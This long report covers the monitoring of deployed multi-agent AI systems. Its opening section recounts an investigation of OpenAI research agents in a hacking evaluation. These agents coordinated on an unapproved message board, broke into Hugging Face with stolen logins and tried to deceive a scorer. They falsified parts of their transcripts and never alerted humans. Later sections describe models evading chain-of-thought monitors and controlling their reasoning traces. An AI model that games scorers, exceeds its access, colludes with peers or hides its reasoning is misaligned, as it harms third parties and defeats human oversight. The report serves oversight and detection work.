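Much of this effort was based on a false belief. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task without using the intended flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine how they obtained the string, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not run this check, which means the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the string.

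### What the agents gave as their reasons

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and these texts are the main evidence of what the agents were after. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons, sometimes several per agent, why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these agents, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or get access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted access to shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

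Only 25 of the 100 agents were acting on a direct assignment from another agent or an agreed division of work. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they saw what the others were doing and expected it to be useful. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack quickly.

The agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One acknowledged this but then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused altogether. It found an account that another agent seemed to be using for the attack, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. Another agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private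 dataset from a hijacked account, calling it social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). The agent that had asked for permission complied.

We can't infer from one refusal how common refusals were. The investigators looked for this kind of reasoning in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, so they could easily have missed other cases. They also do not explain why each of the remaining agents stayed out.

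A search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a human, though between three and six considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed login details was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. When an agent found a private key in the logs, it treated the other agents as the authority and reported the problem to them on the message board.

### How much of this needed a group

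No one at OpenAI asked for a message board or an attack, but the behaviour came from training as well as from interaction between agents. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised other channels, and training reinforced this. Over one training run, the frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first board was open.

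The agents' similarity also partly explains how the boards arose. When OpenAI erased the first board and restarted the tests, new messages appeared within a day. The founder of the main board did not know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. Agents running on the same model and facing the same obstacle had the same idea independently at least twice.

Single agents also went beyond their tasks. On 8 May, before there was any board, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to break out to the internet. On 13 May, an agent with permitted internet access used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login to search for a file.

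Wijk and colleagues judge that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones alone. Some experiments required at least two agents by design, because one ended its run and another read the result. For the rest, the researchers acknowledge that they would need further experiments to know how hard each milestone was.

Nobody has published the comparison that would settle whether the attack emerged from interaction, which would give the same number of agents the same tasks and budgets but block every channel between them. The number matters because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If a lone agent had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into an outside company, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would do so is about 86%, so a single break-in would not show that interaction played a part. It is much harder to explain without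 interaction how several hundred agents pursued the same target within hours, shared tools and divided the work. The coordinated attack can therefore reasonably be called an emergent strategy, although the individual agents were already ready to cheat.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before the attack. A team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the board and to an ExploitGym test, but whoever was on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the shared service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at that time.

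In July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a fault in software. It closed the route that the agents had used, removed a shared password and reported the flaw to the service's developer. These were reasonable repairs, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a service they could all write to. They still had the same reason to look for help, and they found another route within about a day.

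Agents first entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until nine days later. By then the attack had largely died down for other reasons. Many agents, including all the leading coordinators the investigators identified, stopped running early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It claims that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had decided not to stop the test after the alert on 27 June.

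### What the investigators could and could not see

METR took no payment for the investigation, though OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about 400,000 dollars. OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The account of the warnings OpenAI missed is therefore the company's own.

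On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These later turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts and estimated that they could see slightly more than 90% of what agents had done on the board. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say the text marks any removal that was important to their conclusions.

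The investigators had too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious code submission in misleadingly mild terms. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate deception but are not confident that they would have detected it.

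The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had learned to falsify parts of them and had done so in about 7%. The falsified entries that investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but investigators may have missed better falsifications, which would be harder to find.

These limits affect some findings more than others. The evidence for the size of the board, the dates and the number of agents involved comes from stored messages and several kinds of check. The account of the agents' motives relies on one model's interpretation of another model's reasoning, and the exact percentages are much less reliable. The investigators also disclose that they considered how the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

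### From an evaluation to ordinary use

This incident was more likely to happen in an evaluation of hacking ability than in most deployments. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. Every task involved attacking software. The research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, was never meant for customers.

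OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have made a large difference. In a test designed after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in a product. In another preliminary test, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both results come from OpenAI itself and concern a kind of misconduct it already knew about.

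Making each agent less likely to attack also does not necessarily reduce a group's risk by the same proportion. Suppose 10% of agents would attack an outside system and the safeguards reduce this to 0.1%. Among 1,200 agents, the expected number falls from 120 to about one. That is a great improvement if the agents cannot communicate. If they share a board, one agent can give the others what it finds, as happened with the Hugging Face login details on 10 July. The safeguards might make the others less willing to use what they receive, but only a test with communicating agents would show how much less.

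Other conditions behind the incident are ordinary. The invented insurer's orchestrator can face an impossible deadline, several copies of each agent run at once, and the agents can leave each other messages in their shared notes. If an assessment agent found a wording that always led the orchestrator to send a claim straight to payment, it could save that wording in the notes, and the other copies could use it without any of them hacking anything.

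The insurer's system is much smaller, with about seven claims in progress at a time, so fewer agents could find such a shortcut. But the notes last longer than any one claim, so a shortcut found once would remain available to every later run. To test whether a rise in unchecked claims depends on the agents sharing notes, the insurer can process the same trial claims twice, once with shared notes and once with each copy limited to its own.

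## What to measure in a running system

The insurer can test its agents in a sandbox with and without shared notes, but it can't do this for every claim it handles. In daily use it relies on indicators, which are quantities a deployer measures on the running system because it expects them to change when the agents' behaviour changes. A good indicator changes before harm occurs. Fraud losses appear too late to give warning, but the share of claims sent to payment without a fraud check is available the same evening.

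An indicator should also respond to the behaviour of interest and to little else. Total payments are a poor indicator because a hailstorm raises them too, while the skip rate for one kind of claim should stay the same in a hailstorm. Agents should also find it hard to score well on an indicator without behaving well. The number of completed checks is a weak indicator for this reason, because a ten-second check counts as much as a six-minute one.

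Finally, the insurer has to be able to afford the indicator. If an investigator examined every claim before payment, at more than 21 euros per claim, the insurer would spend more than the 20,800 euros a day it expects to lose to fraud. The cheapest indicators are often the easiest to satisfy, so a sensible compromise is to record the skip rate on every claim and have an investigator repeat a few of the completed checks each day.

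### Indicators at four levels

The Australian Government's addendum on AI agents to its AI technical standard requires government agencies to monitor individual agents and the whole system. It suggests tracking the sequence of the agents' actions, their exchanges with each other, their memory, changes to their permissions, and whether they stay within their permitted scope. The list does not include a measure of how well the human reviewers are coping, although a system also becomes less safe when they have too much to read.

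| Level | Indicator | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Skipped checks | Required steps that an agent leaves out | Checks that run but examine little |
| Agent | Waivers | Requirements that an agent openly sets aside more often | Exceptions recorded under another name |
| Agent | Refusals | Weaker resistance to improper requests, or excessive caution | Harmful requests that the agent does not recognise |
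| Handoff | Rules missing on arrival | Constraint drift in summaries and messages | Rules that arrive but have no effect |
| Handoff | Widened permissions | Authority that grows through delegation | Misuse of a permission that the task requires |
| Group | Correlated actions | Copying, shared conventions, coordination | Strategies in which each agent does something different |
| Group | New communication channels | Messages outside the approved routes | Coordination through permitted notes or through prices |
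| Group | Profit above the competitive level | Sellers that keep prices high | Strategies that do not affect prices |
| Human overseers | Age of the oldest case in the queue | Reviewers who are falling behind | Reviewers who keep up by reading less |
| Human overseers | Time per review | Hurried approvals | Slow reviews that are still careless |
| Human overseers | Override rate | A change in how often reviewers disagree with agents | Whether the agents or the reviewers have changed |

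Handoffs are convenient to measure because software can compare what one agent sent with what the next received. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated coding task in which a user asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests and merge changes once certain conditions were met. Astra, the model under test, gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. Comparing the permissions the helper needed with those it received would reveal the problem on the first day, even if its behaviour looked normal for weeks.

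Correlation between agents' actions should be compared with a baseline. Suppose two copies of the assessment agent each waive 10% of the doubtful documents they see. If they decided independently, both would waive the same document 1% of the time. If both do so 6% of the time, their decisions are correlated. Some correlation will exist at release, because the copies share a model and some documents deserve a waiver, so the insurer should look for an increase from that level.

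The indicators for human overseers have to be interpreted together. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 claims a day and spends 12 minutes on each, which fills eight hours. If the agents start escalating 60 claims a day, either the queue grows by 20 claims a day or the time per review falls to eight minutes. An insurer that tracks only the queue would miss the second outcome. The override rate is even harder to interpret, because it falls both when agents improve and when tired reviewers approve everything. Planting known errors among the cases can show which explanation is right.

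Some of these counts depend on another language model, for example one that reads messages to find missing rules. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used such a monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the counts as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. If a monitor catches 80% of the rules lost at handoffs and reports eight a day, the true number is about ten. A monitor that catches 95% would report nine or ten, and the insurer could mistake the increase for a change in its agents. The insurer therefore also has to log changes to the monitor.

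### How a general score can hide a doubled risk

A deployer with many indicators may want to combine them into one number. Banks have long done something similar with the population stability index, which measures how far a set of shares has moved from its baseline:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a category's share at the baseline, q is its share now, and the sum runs over all categories. Categories that grow and categories that shrink both add to the total, because the two factors in each term always have the same sign.

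Suppose the invented insurer's assessment agent has three ways to deal with a doubtful document. It can check the document with whoever issued it, query the claimant, or waive the requirement. (These waivers are separate from skipped fraud checks, which stay at 1% of claims.)

| Action | Share at release (p) | Share now (q) | (q − p) × ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 60% | 50% | 0.0182 |
| Query | 30% | 30% | 0 |
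| Waive | 10% | 20% | 0.0693 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0875 |

The index is about 0.088. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary limits to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, where a value below 0.10 required no action and one above 0.25 indicated a material change. By that standard the insurer would do nothing, although the agent now waives twice as many documents.

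The alarm would also go off if the agent checked 45% of the documents, queried 45% and still waived 10%, which gives an index of 0.104. The extra queries might annoy claimants, but the insurer would have much less reason to worry than in the first case because waivers would not have increased.

Rare actions can change even more before the index rises noticeably. For example, the orchestrator skips fraud checks on 1% of claims at release. With two categories, checked and skipped, a rise to 3% gives an index of only 0.022. The index doesn't reach 0.1 until the skip rate passes 6%, when the extra expected loss is more than 4,000 euros a day.

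The limits also don't depend on the number of cases. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases spread over ten equally common categories, the index exceeded 0.25 in almost 24% of them, although nothing had changed. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, also object that banks use the limits without considering error rates.

Potgieter and colleagues propose limiting the largest shift in any one category, with the limit set no higher than the smallest baseline share. For the fraud checks, that limit could be at most one percentage point, so a rise from 1% to 3% would exceed it. This is an improvement for rare actions, but it doesn't solve the problem with the documents, because the doubled waivers are a shift of 10 points and the extra questions a shift of 15. A formula that treats all categories alike can't reflect the insurer's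 knowledge that a waiver matters more than a query. The insurer should therefore track waivers separately and keep the general index for changes that nobody thought to list.

OpenAI's simulation of coding work is a real example of the same problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a monitor flag misconduct. Serious flags fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra, and minor ones fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. But flags for searching for login details became more frequent. A deployer that looked only at the totals would have missed this increase in the kind of behaviour that let agents into Hugging Face.

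### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a general score for multi-agent systems, the Agent Stability Index. It combines 12 components, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The components form four groups with fixed weights.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of written reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
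| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, parameters |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handoff, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

For each window of 50 interactions, the software averages the components within each group, multiplies each average by its weight and adds the results to get the index. It reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

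The list is a useful reminder of what a deployer can measure. For example, the number of messages per handoff and adherence to roles are easy to record and rarely appear in ordinary software monitoring. But no component of the index counts skipped safety checks, lost rules or widened permissions. An orchestrator that skips more fraud checks would affect the index only through changes in the order of its calls or the tasks that each agent handles.

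The weights weaken such a signal further. If one of the three tool components fell from 1 to 0 and every other component stayed at 1, the index would drop only to about 0.92. If all three fell to 0, it would drop to 0.75, which is still not below the alarm level. An agent could therefore change its use of tools completely without triggering an alarm, as long as its answers and its interactions with other agents stayed the same.

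Rath reports that drift lowers the success rate from 87.3% to 50.6% and raises human interventions from 0.31 to 0.98 per task, with the first detectable drift appearing after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, in which the simulation's own settings determined which answers were correct. They show what would happen if agents behaved as the simulation assumes, and no one has confirmed them in a deployed system. The paper's discussion of its limits describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, which obscures the fact that they were simulated.

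Some of the paper's interpretations also go beyond its numbers. It calls behavioural boundaries the fastest-declining group, at 46%, and response consistency the most resilient, at 45%, although the two figures differ by only one percentage point. It also finds that systems with long-term memory are more stable, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that stored notes made real models less safe. Both results could be true, because an agent can be stable and still unsafe if it wrongly approves the same claims every day.

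### Why a monitoring score should stay out of the reward

An indicator is useful only as long as it changes with the behaviour it measures, and rewarding an agent for a good value can break that link. Suppose the insurer trains its assessment agent to record fewer waivers. The agent can earn the reward by checking more documents, but it can also send the claimant a pointless question, accept any reply, and record a query instead of a waiver. If training favours the second method, which is quicker, recorded waivers fall while the agent accepts as many doubtful documents as before, and the insurer can no longer use the number of waivers to detect the problem.

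The same can happen without training if the insurer chooses prompts based on the waivers recorded for each one, or if agents save notes on which actions got good ratings.

It is still worth rewarding a fast claim only if the fraud check has finished, but the completion rate then stops being independent evidence of good behaviour. The insurer needs another measure that no agent's reward depends on, such as how much fraud investigators find when they repeat a random sample of finished checks. It should also keep those results out of the notes that agents can read, and avoid using them to choose between prompts every week.

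### What reasoning traces add

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can sometimes tell apart agents whose actions look the same. If the assessment agent approves a false invoice, its trace might show whether it overlooked the problem or noticed it and approved the invoice to save time, which the action log doesn't show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring traces for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile.

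OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To measure it, the company has one model perform a task and a second model answer a question about what the first one did, based on the first model's reasoning, its actions, or both. The second model's score, a measure also used in *Monitoring Monitorability*, is the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

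In these tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. The difference mattered less for severe and destructive acts, because the acts alone were usually incriminating enough. Traces help most with subtle cases, such as a model that deliberately does poor work.

### Why traces are becoming less dependable

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its traces. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra breaks fewer safety restrictions overall. But the system card also reports lower monitorability in tests without such instructions. Astra's traces were often shorter, and sometimes empty. Most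 of the gap closed when the researchers compared traces of similar length, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those, something in the prompt had influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces appeared independent of that influence.

OpenAI also tests whether a model can control its own trace, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower-case letters. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning. In March 2026 the company published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September the results had changed. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Being able to disguise reasoning is no evidence that a model does so in ordinary work, but people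 monitoring a model can no longer assume that it can't.

Reasoning traces may keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better-trained base models and some changes in architecture allow more reasoning without written text, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and text generated by other models can make traces easier to control. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which can repeat part of their internal computation without writing anything down. Their main fear was that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

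Rewards can also make traces less useful for monitoring. If training punishes a model whenever its trace mentions cheating, the model can learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI once accidentally let traces affect training rewards, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing, and the reviewer judged that it removed about 80% of the added concern. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that may avoid the problem. It favours traces that carry information about the model's output, whether that output is good or bad, and does not use a monitor's verdict. Monitorability improved in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The result is promising, but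 those models were built for the experiment.

A reasoning trace that looks honest can still mislead a monitor. In a UK AISI simulation, described in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for each act. The monitor and agent also belong to the same model family and may share blind spots.

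This result conflicts with OpenAI's own tests, in which traces helped, and a single comparison of unknown size isn't enough to show which is right. The insurer can guard against both possibilities by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, and by letting a trace raise suspicion but never lower it. This would produce more false alarms. Because agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts, the log of actions should be written by software that the agents can't access.

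### What logging costs and who holds the logs

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) say in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message would be impractical for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Automated monitoring also adds computing costs. OpenAI, which monitors all of Astra's work with tools, describes these costs as significant but gives no figure.

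Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging only a sample of the traffic and watching the riskiest systems most closely, as computer security teams do. Sampling suits common events better than rare ones. If the insurer logged one claim in 1,000, it would record one claim a day. If the fraud check were skipped on 1% of claims, a skipped check would appear in the log about once every 100 days. A yes-or-no field that records whether the check ran takes almost no storage, so the insurer can log it for every claim. It can then save full transcripts for a random sample, for claims without a check, and for large payments.

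Monitoring in two stages can also reduce computation. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic, which cut the extra computation for its misuse filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. Suppose the light check adds 0.5% and the thorough one would add 23% if it ran on everything. If the light check flags 2% of the traffic, the total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 23, or just under 1%. The two stages miss more cases than the thorough check would alone, because it runs only on what the light check flags. If each stage catches 90% of the cases that reach it, the two together catch 81%.

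People still have to review what the software flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and that false alarms lead them to miss important signals. A new indicator that produces 50 alerts a day can therefore make a system less safe if nobody has time to check them.

The records also belong to different firms, a problem that money can't solve. The insurer has the handoffs and payments, but its model supplier may keep the full reasoning traces, and the vehicle-price provider knows when it changed its data source. Outside testers can also lack access to records. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's traces for two days but had no access to those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

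Some indicators need records from several firms. For example, the repair firms' profit above the competitive level depends on both firms' costs, and each firm knows only its own. A competition authority with the power to demand both firms' records could calculate this profit.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared log format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. They want the format to include privacy rules from the start, including who may read the logs and how long firms keep them. These rules matter for claims files that contain medical details. Without waiting for such a standard, the insurer can specify in its contracts which events a supplier must log, how long it must keep the records, and how quickly it must hand them over after an incident.

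## How large a change must be before it counts

Once the insurer records its skip rate, it needs a threshold at which it treats a change as real and someone must respond. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one delays real ones. At release, the orchestrator skips about ten fraud checks a day, with some variation by chance. An alarm set at 15 skipped checks a day would go off falsely about once every 12 days. An alarm set at 20 would do so only about once every 300 days, but if the true skip rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the count would still stay below 20 on almost half of all days.

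A daily count also ignores evidence from earlier days. If the alarm is set at 15 skipped checks, five days in a row with 14 each would not trigger it, although 70 in 5,000 claims is well above the expected 50. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence over from one claim to the next.

### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose the insurer wants to detect a rise in the skip rate from 1% to 3%. The software keeps a running sum W, which starts at zero, and updates it after each claim:

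- after a skipped check, W becomes W + ln(0.03 / 0.01), which adds ln(3), or about 1.10
- after a completed check, W becomes W + ln(0.97 / 0.99), which subtracts about 0.02, but W never goes below zero

Each step in the running total W measures how much more likely the outcome, a skipped or completed check, is at a skip rate of 3% than at 1%. About 54 completed checks cancel one skipped check. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h.

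At a skip rate of 1%, the steps average −0.009 per claim, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 3% they average +0.013, and the sum climbs. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains why the sum must not fall below zero. Otherwise, a month of normal operation would take the insurer's sum down to about −277, and after a real change it would take three weeks just to climb back to zero.

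With h = ln(100,000), or about 11.5, false alarms come on average at least 100,000 claims apart. This is Lorden's bound. *E-detectors* (2022) proves a more general version with a betting argument. At every claim, a gambler stakes one new euro that the rate has just risen to 3%. A skipped check triples each open bet, and a completed check shrinks it by about 2%. If the rate is still 1%, the bets are fair, because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1, so on average the gambler holds exactly as much as he has staked. The alarm sounds when one bet reaches 100,000 euros. By then he has staked at least that much on average, which takes at least 100,000 claims at one euro per claim.

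Detection takes roughly 875 claims (11.5 / 0.0132). In that time the orchestrator skips about 26 checks instead of the usual nine. According to *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026), Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other test has a shorter worst-case delay for the same average gap between false alarms, provided the observations are independent and both rates are known.

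Making the guaranteed gap between false alarms ten times longer adds only about 175 claims to the detection delay. Detecting a smaller change takes far more claims, about 2,900 for a rise from 1% to 2%. The test for a rise to 3% is also nearly useless for detecting small rises, because the sum still tends to fall as long as the true rate is below about 1.8%. The insurer therefore has to decide first what size of change would matter.

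### From claims to days

Detection takes longer when people have to audit the checks by hand. Suppose auditors can review 50 checks a day, and the share of careless checks rises from 1% to 3%. If a careless check catches nothing, the rise costs the insurer 1,600 euros a day, the same as an equal rise in skipped checks.

| | All 1,000 claims logged, h = 11.5 | 50 claims audited, h = 11.5 | 50 claims audited, h = 8.5 |
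|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 21 hours | about 17 days | 13 days |
| Guaranteed average gap between false alarms | 100 days | 5.5 years | 100 days |
| Extra fraud losses before detection (euros) | 1,400 | 28,000 | 20,700 |

With so few audits, a guarantee of 5.5 years is more than the insurer needs, and the lower threshold saves it over four days. It can save more time by auditing faster when something looks wrong, as *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes. If the auditors switched to 200 checks a day once the sum passed 4, they would reach the original threshold of 11.5 in about nine days instead of 17.

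How much staff can trust an alarm also depends on how often real changes happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly tests of 189 commercial model services over more than four months. The tests found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per service every 20 months. At that rate, if vendor changes were the only cause of drift and false alarms came every 100 days, about six out of seven alarms would be false.

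The problem is worse for a monitor that judges each case separately. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* (2026), which predicts when an agent will break a safety rule, caught over 90% of violations at its best settings while flagging fewer than 15% of safe runs. If one claim in 1,000 involved a violation, the insurer could get up to 150 false alarms for each real case. This can be hard to see in published tests, because they contain a far higher share of bad cases than ordinary work does. In three of the detector studies covered by *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), attacks made up between 39% and about 50% of the test cases.

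### When claims are not independent

The calculation assumes that, at a given skip rate, one skipped check doesn't make the next more likely. If that is true, Lorden's bound is very cautious. The sum can leave zero only when the orchestrator skips a check, so the actual average gap between false alarms at h = 11.5 would be more than ten million claims. The insurer could lower h to about 7, detect the change in about 530 claims, and still expect around 100,000 claims between false alarms.

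But suppose the orchestrator skips checks in runs of five, perhaps because several claims from one repair firm arrive together. The average rate is still 1%, but each run adds 5.5 to the sum, and three runs close together set off the alarm. Even at h = 11.5, false alarms would then come about once a week. The insurer can look for this by feeding its logs from the weeks after release through the test in their original order and counting the alarms.

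Copies of one model cause the same difficulty, because they tend to fail together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics to teams of agents. If any two of n agents have a correlation of ρ, together they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 agents are worth about two independent ones, and with 0.1 they are worth about nine. Measured correlations can be high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Different models help somewhat, but the nine judges from seven model families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) still amounted to only about two.

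If 100 copies of the assessment agent read the same bad note and all waive a document, the insurer has evidence about one note, not 100 separate signs of drift, though the harm may be 100 times as large.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

The test also needs a baseline rate, here 1%. The insurer can freeze this baseline at the rate it recorded at release, or use a rolling baseline calculated only from recent data, such as the last 30 days. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two in a simulation in which five agents with memories asked each other questions. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. With a frozen baseline, the monitor raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers, although nothing was wrong. A rolling baseline of the last 200 steps avoided most of these alarms.

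The researchers then made one agent replace more and more of its answers with a fixed phrase. When this change took ten steps, the monitor with the rolling baseline detected it. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved with the behaviour, and the monitor mostly did not flag the change while the other agents became less accurate. Helm and colleagues show that a cumulative sum does not solve this problem if its baseline also rolls. They suspect that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and detect every slow change, but they have not proved it.

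The insurer would face the same kind of slow change if selection for speed raised its skip rate by one percentage point a month. An alarm set to go off when the rate triples from one month to the next would never do so, because the largest proportional increase is the first, from 1% to 2%. The cumulative-sum test with a frozen baseline would trigger an alarm within the first few months.

The frozen baseline is better for safety checks, since the insurer has no reason to let the baseline skip rate follow the agents' habits. The insurer should change it only when someone approves a new way of working, such as an exemption for broken windows. A rolling baseline can run alongside it to detect sudden changes in indicators that can legitimately change over time, such as summary length.

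A seasonal change in the mix of claims can raise the overall skip rate without any drift. This needs a different correction. The insurer can give each kind of claim its own baseline within the same sum. Suppose that at release the orchestrator skipped 2% of checks on small claims and 0.5% on large ones. If the insurer tests for a tripling of both rates, every skipped check still adds ln(3), but a completed check subtracts about 0.042 on a small claim and 0.010 on a large one. The sum then allows for more skipped checks when there are more small claims.

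### Many indicators at once

An insurer with 20 indicators has 20 chances of a false alarm. If each test alone guarantees an average of at least 100 days between false alarms, all 20 together guarantee only five days. To restore the guarantee to 100 days, the insurer can raise h from 11.5 to about 14.5 on each test, which delays detection of the rise in skipped checks by only about 230 claims. This correction works even if the indicators move together, because the average total of the gambler's fair bets does not depend on how the bets are related.

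When one indicator is split into many groups, each group's test takes longer because it has fewer cases. Suppose travel claims are 5% of the total, and the orchestrator starts to skip 3% of checks on travel claims alone. The overall rate rises only to 1.1%, which the test on all claims would miss. A separate test for travel claims would catch the change, but with 50 such claims a day it would need more than two weeks. Other ways of correcting for many tests also have drawbacks. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, explains that if a method limits the share of alarms that are false, its threshold can rise over time, so a late change may also take a long time to detect.

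### A test that allows constant checking

Staff can also create false alarms by repeating an ordinary statistical test whenever new data arrive. At the 5% level, a false alarm occurs about once in every 20 tests if the tests are independent. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that without independence, the average number of tests before a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 10.5. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated error rate however often staff check the result.

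Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested how well the two approaches detect a change in a language model that scores a product's answers, a problem that any deployer with an automated monitor may face. At every fifth item, the current version of this model, the judge, rescored one of 200 answers that people had already rated, and the tests tracked the gap between its scores and theirs. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 items, and any change in the judge came at item 300.

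| Result on the first dataset | Repeated ordinary test | Calibrated Page–Hinkley test | Anytime-valid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without any change that raised a false alarm | 75% | 8% | 3% |
| Runs in which it detected a switch to another model version | 73% | 8% | 97% |

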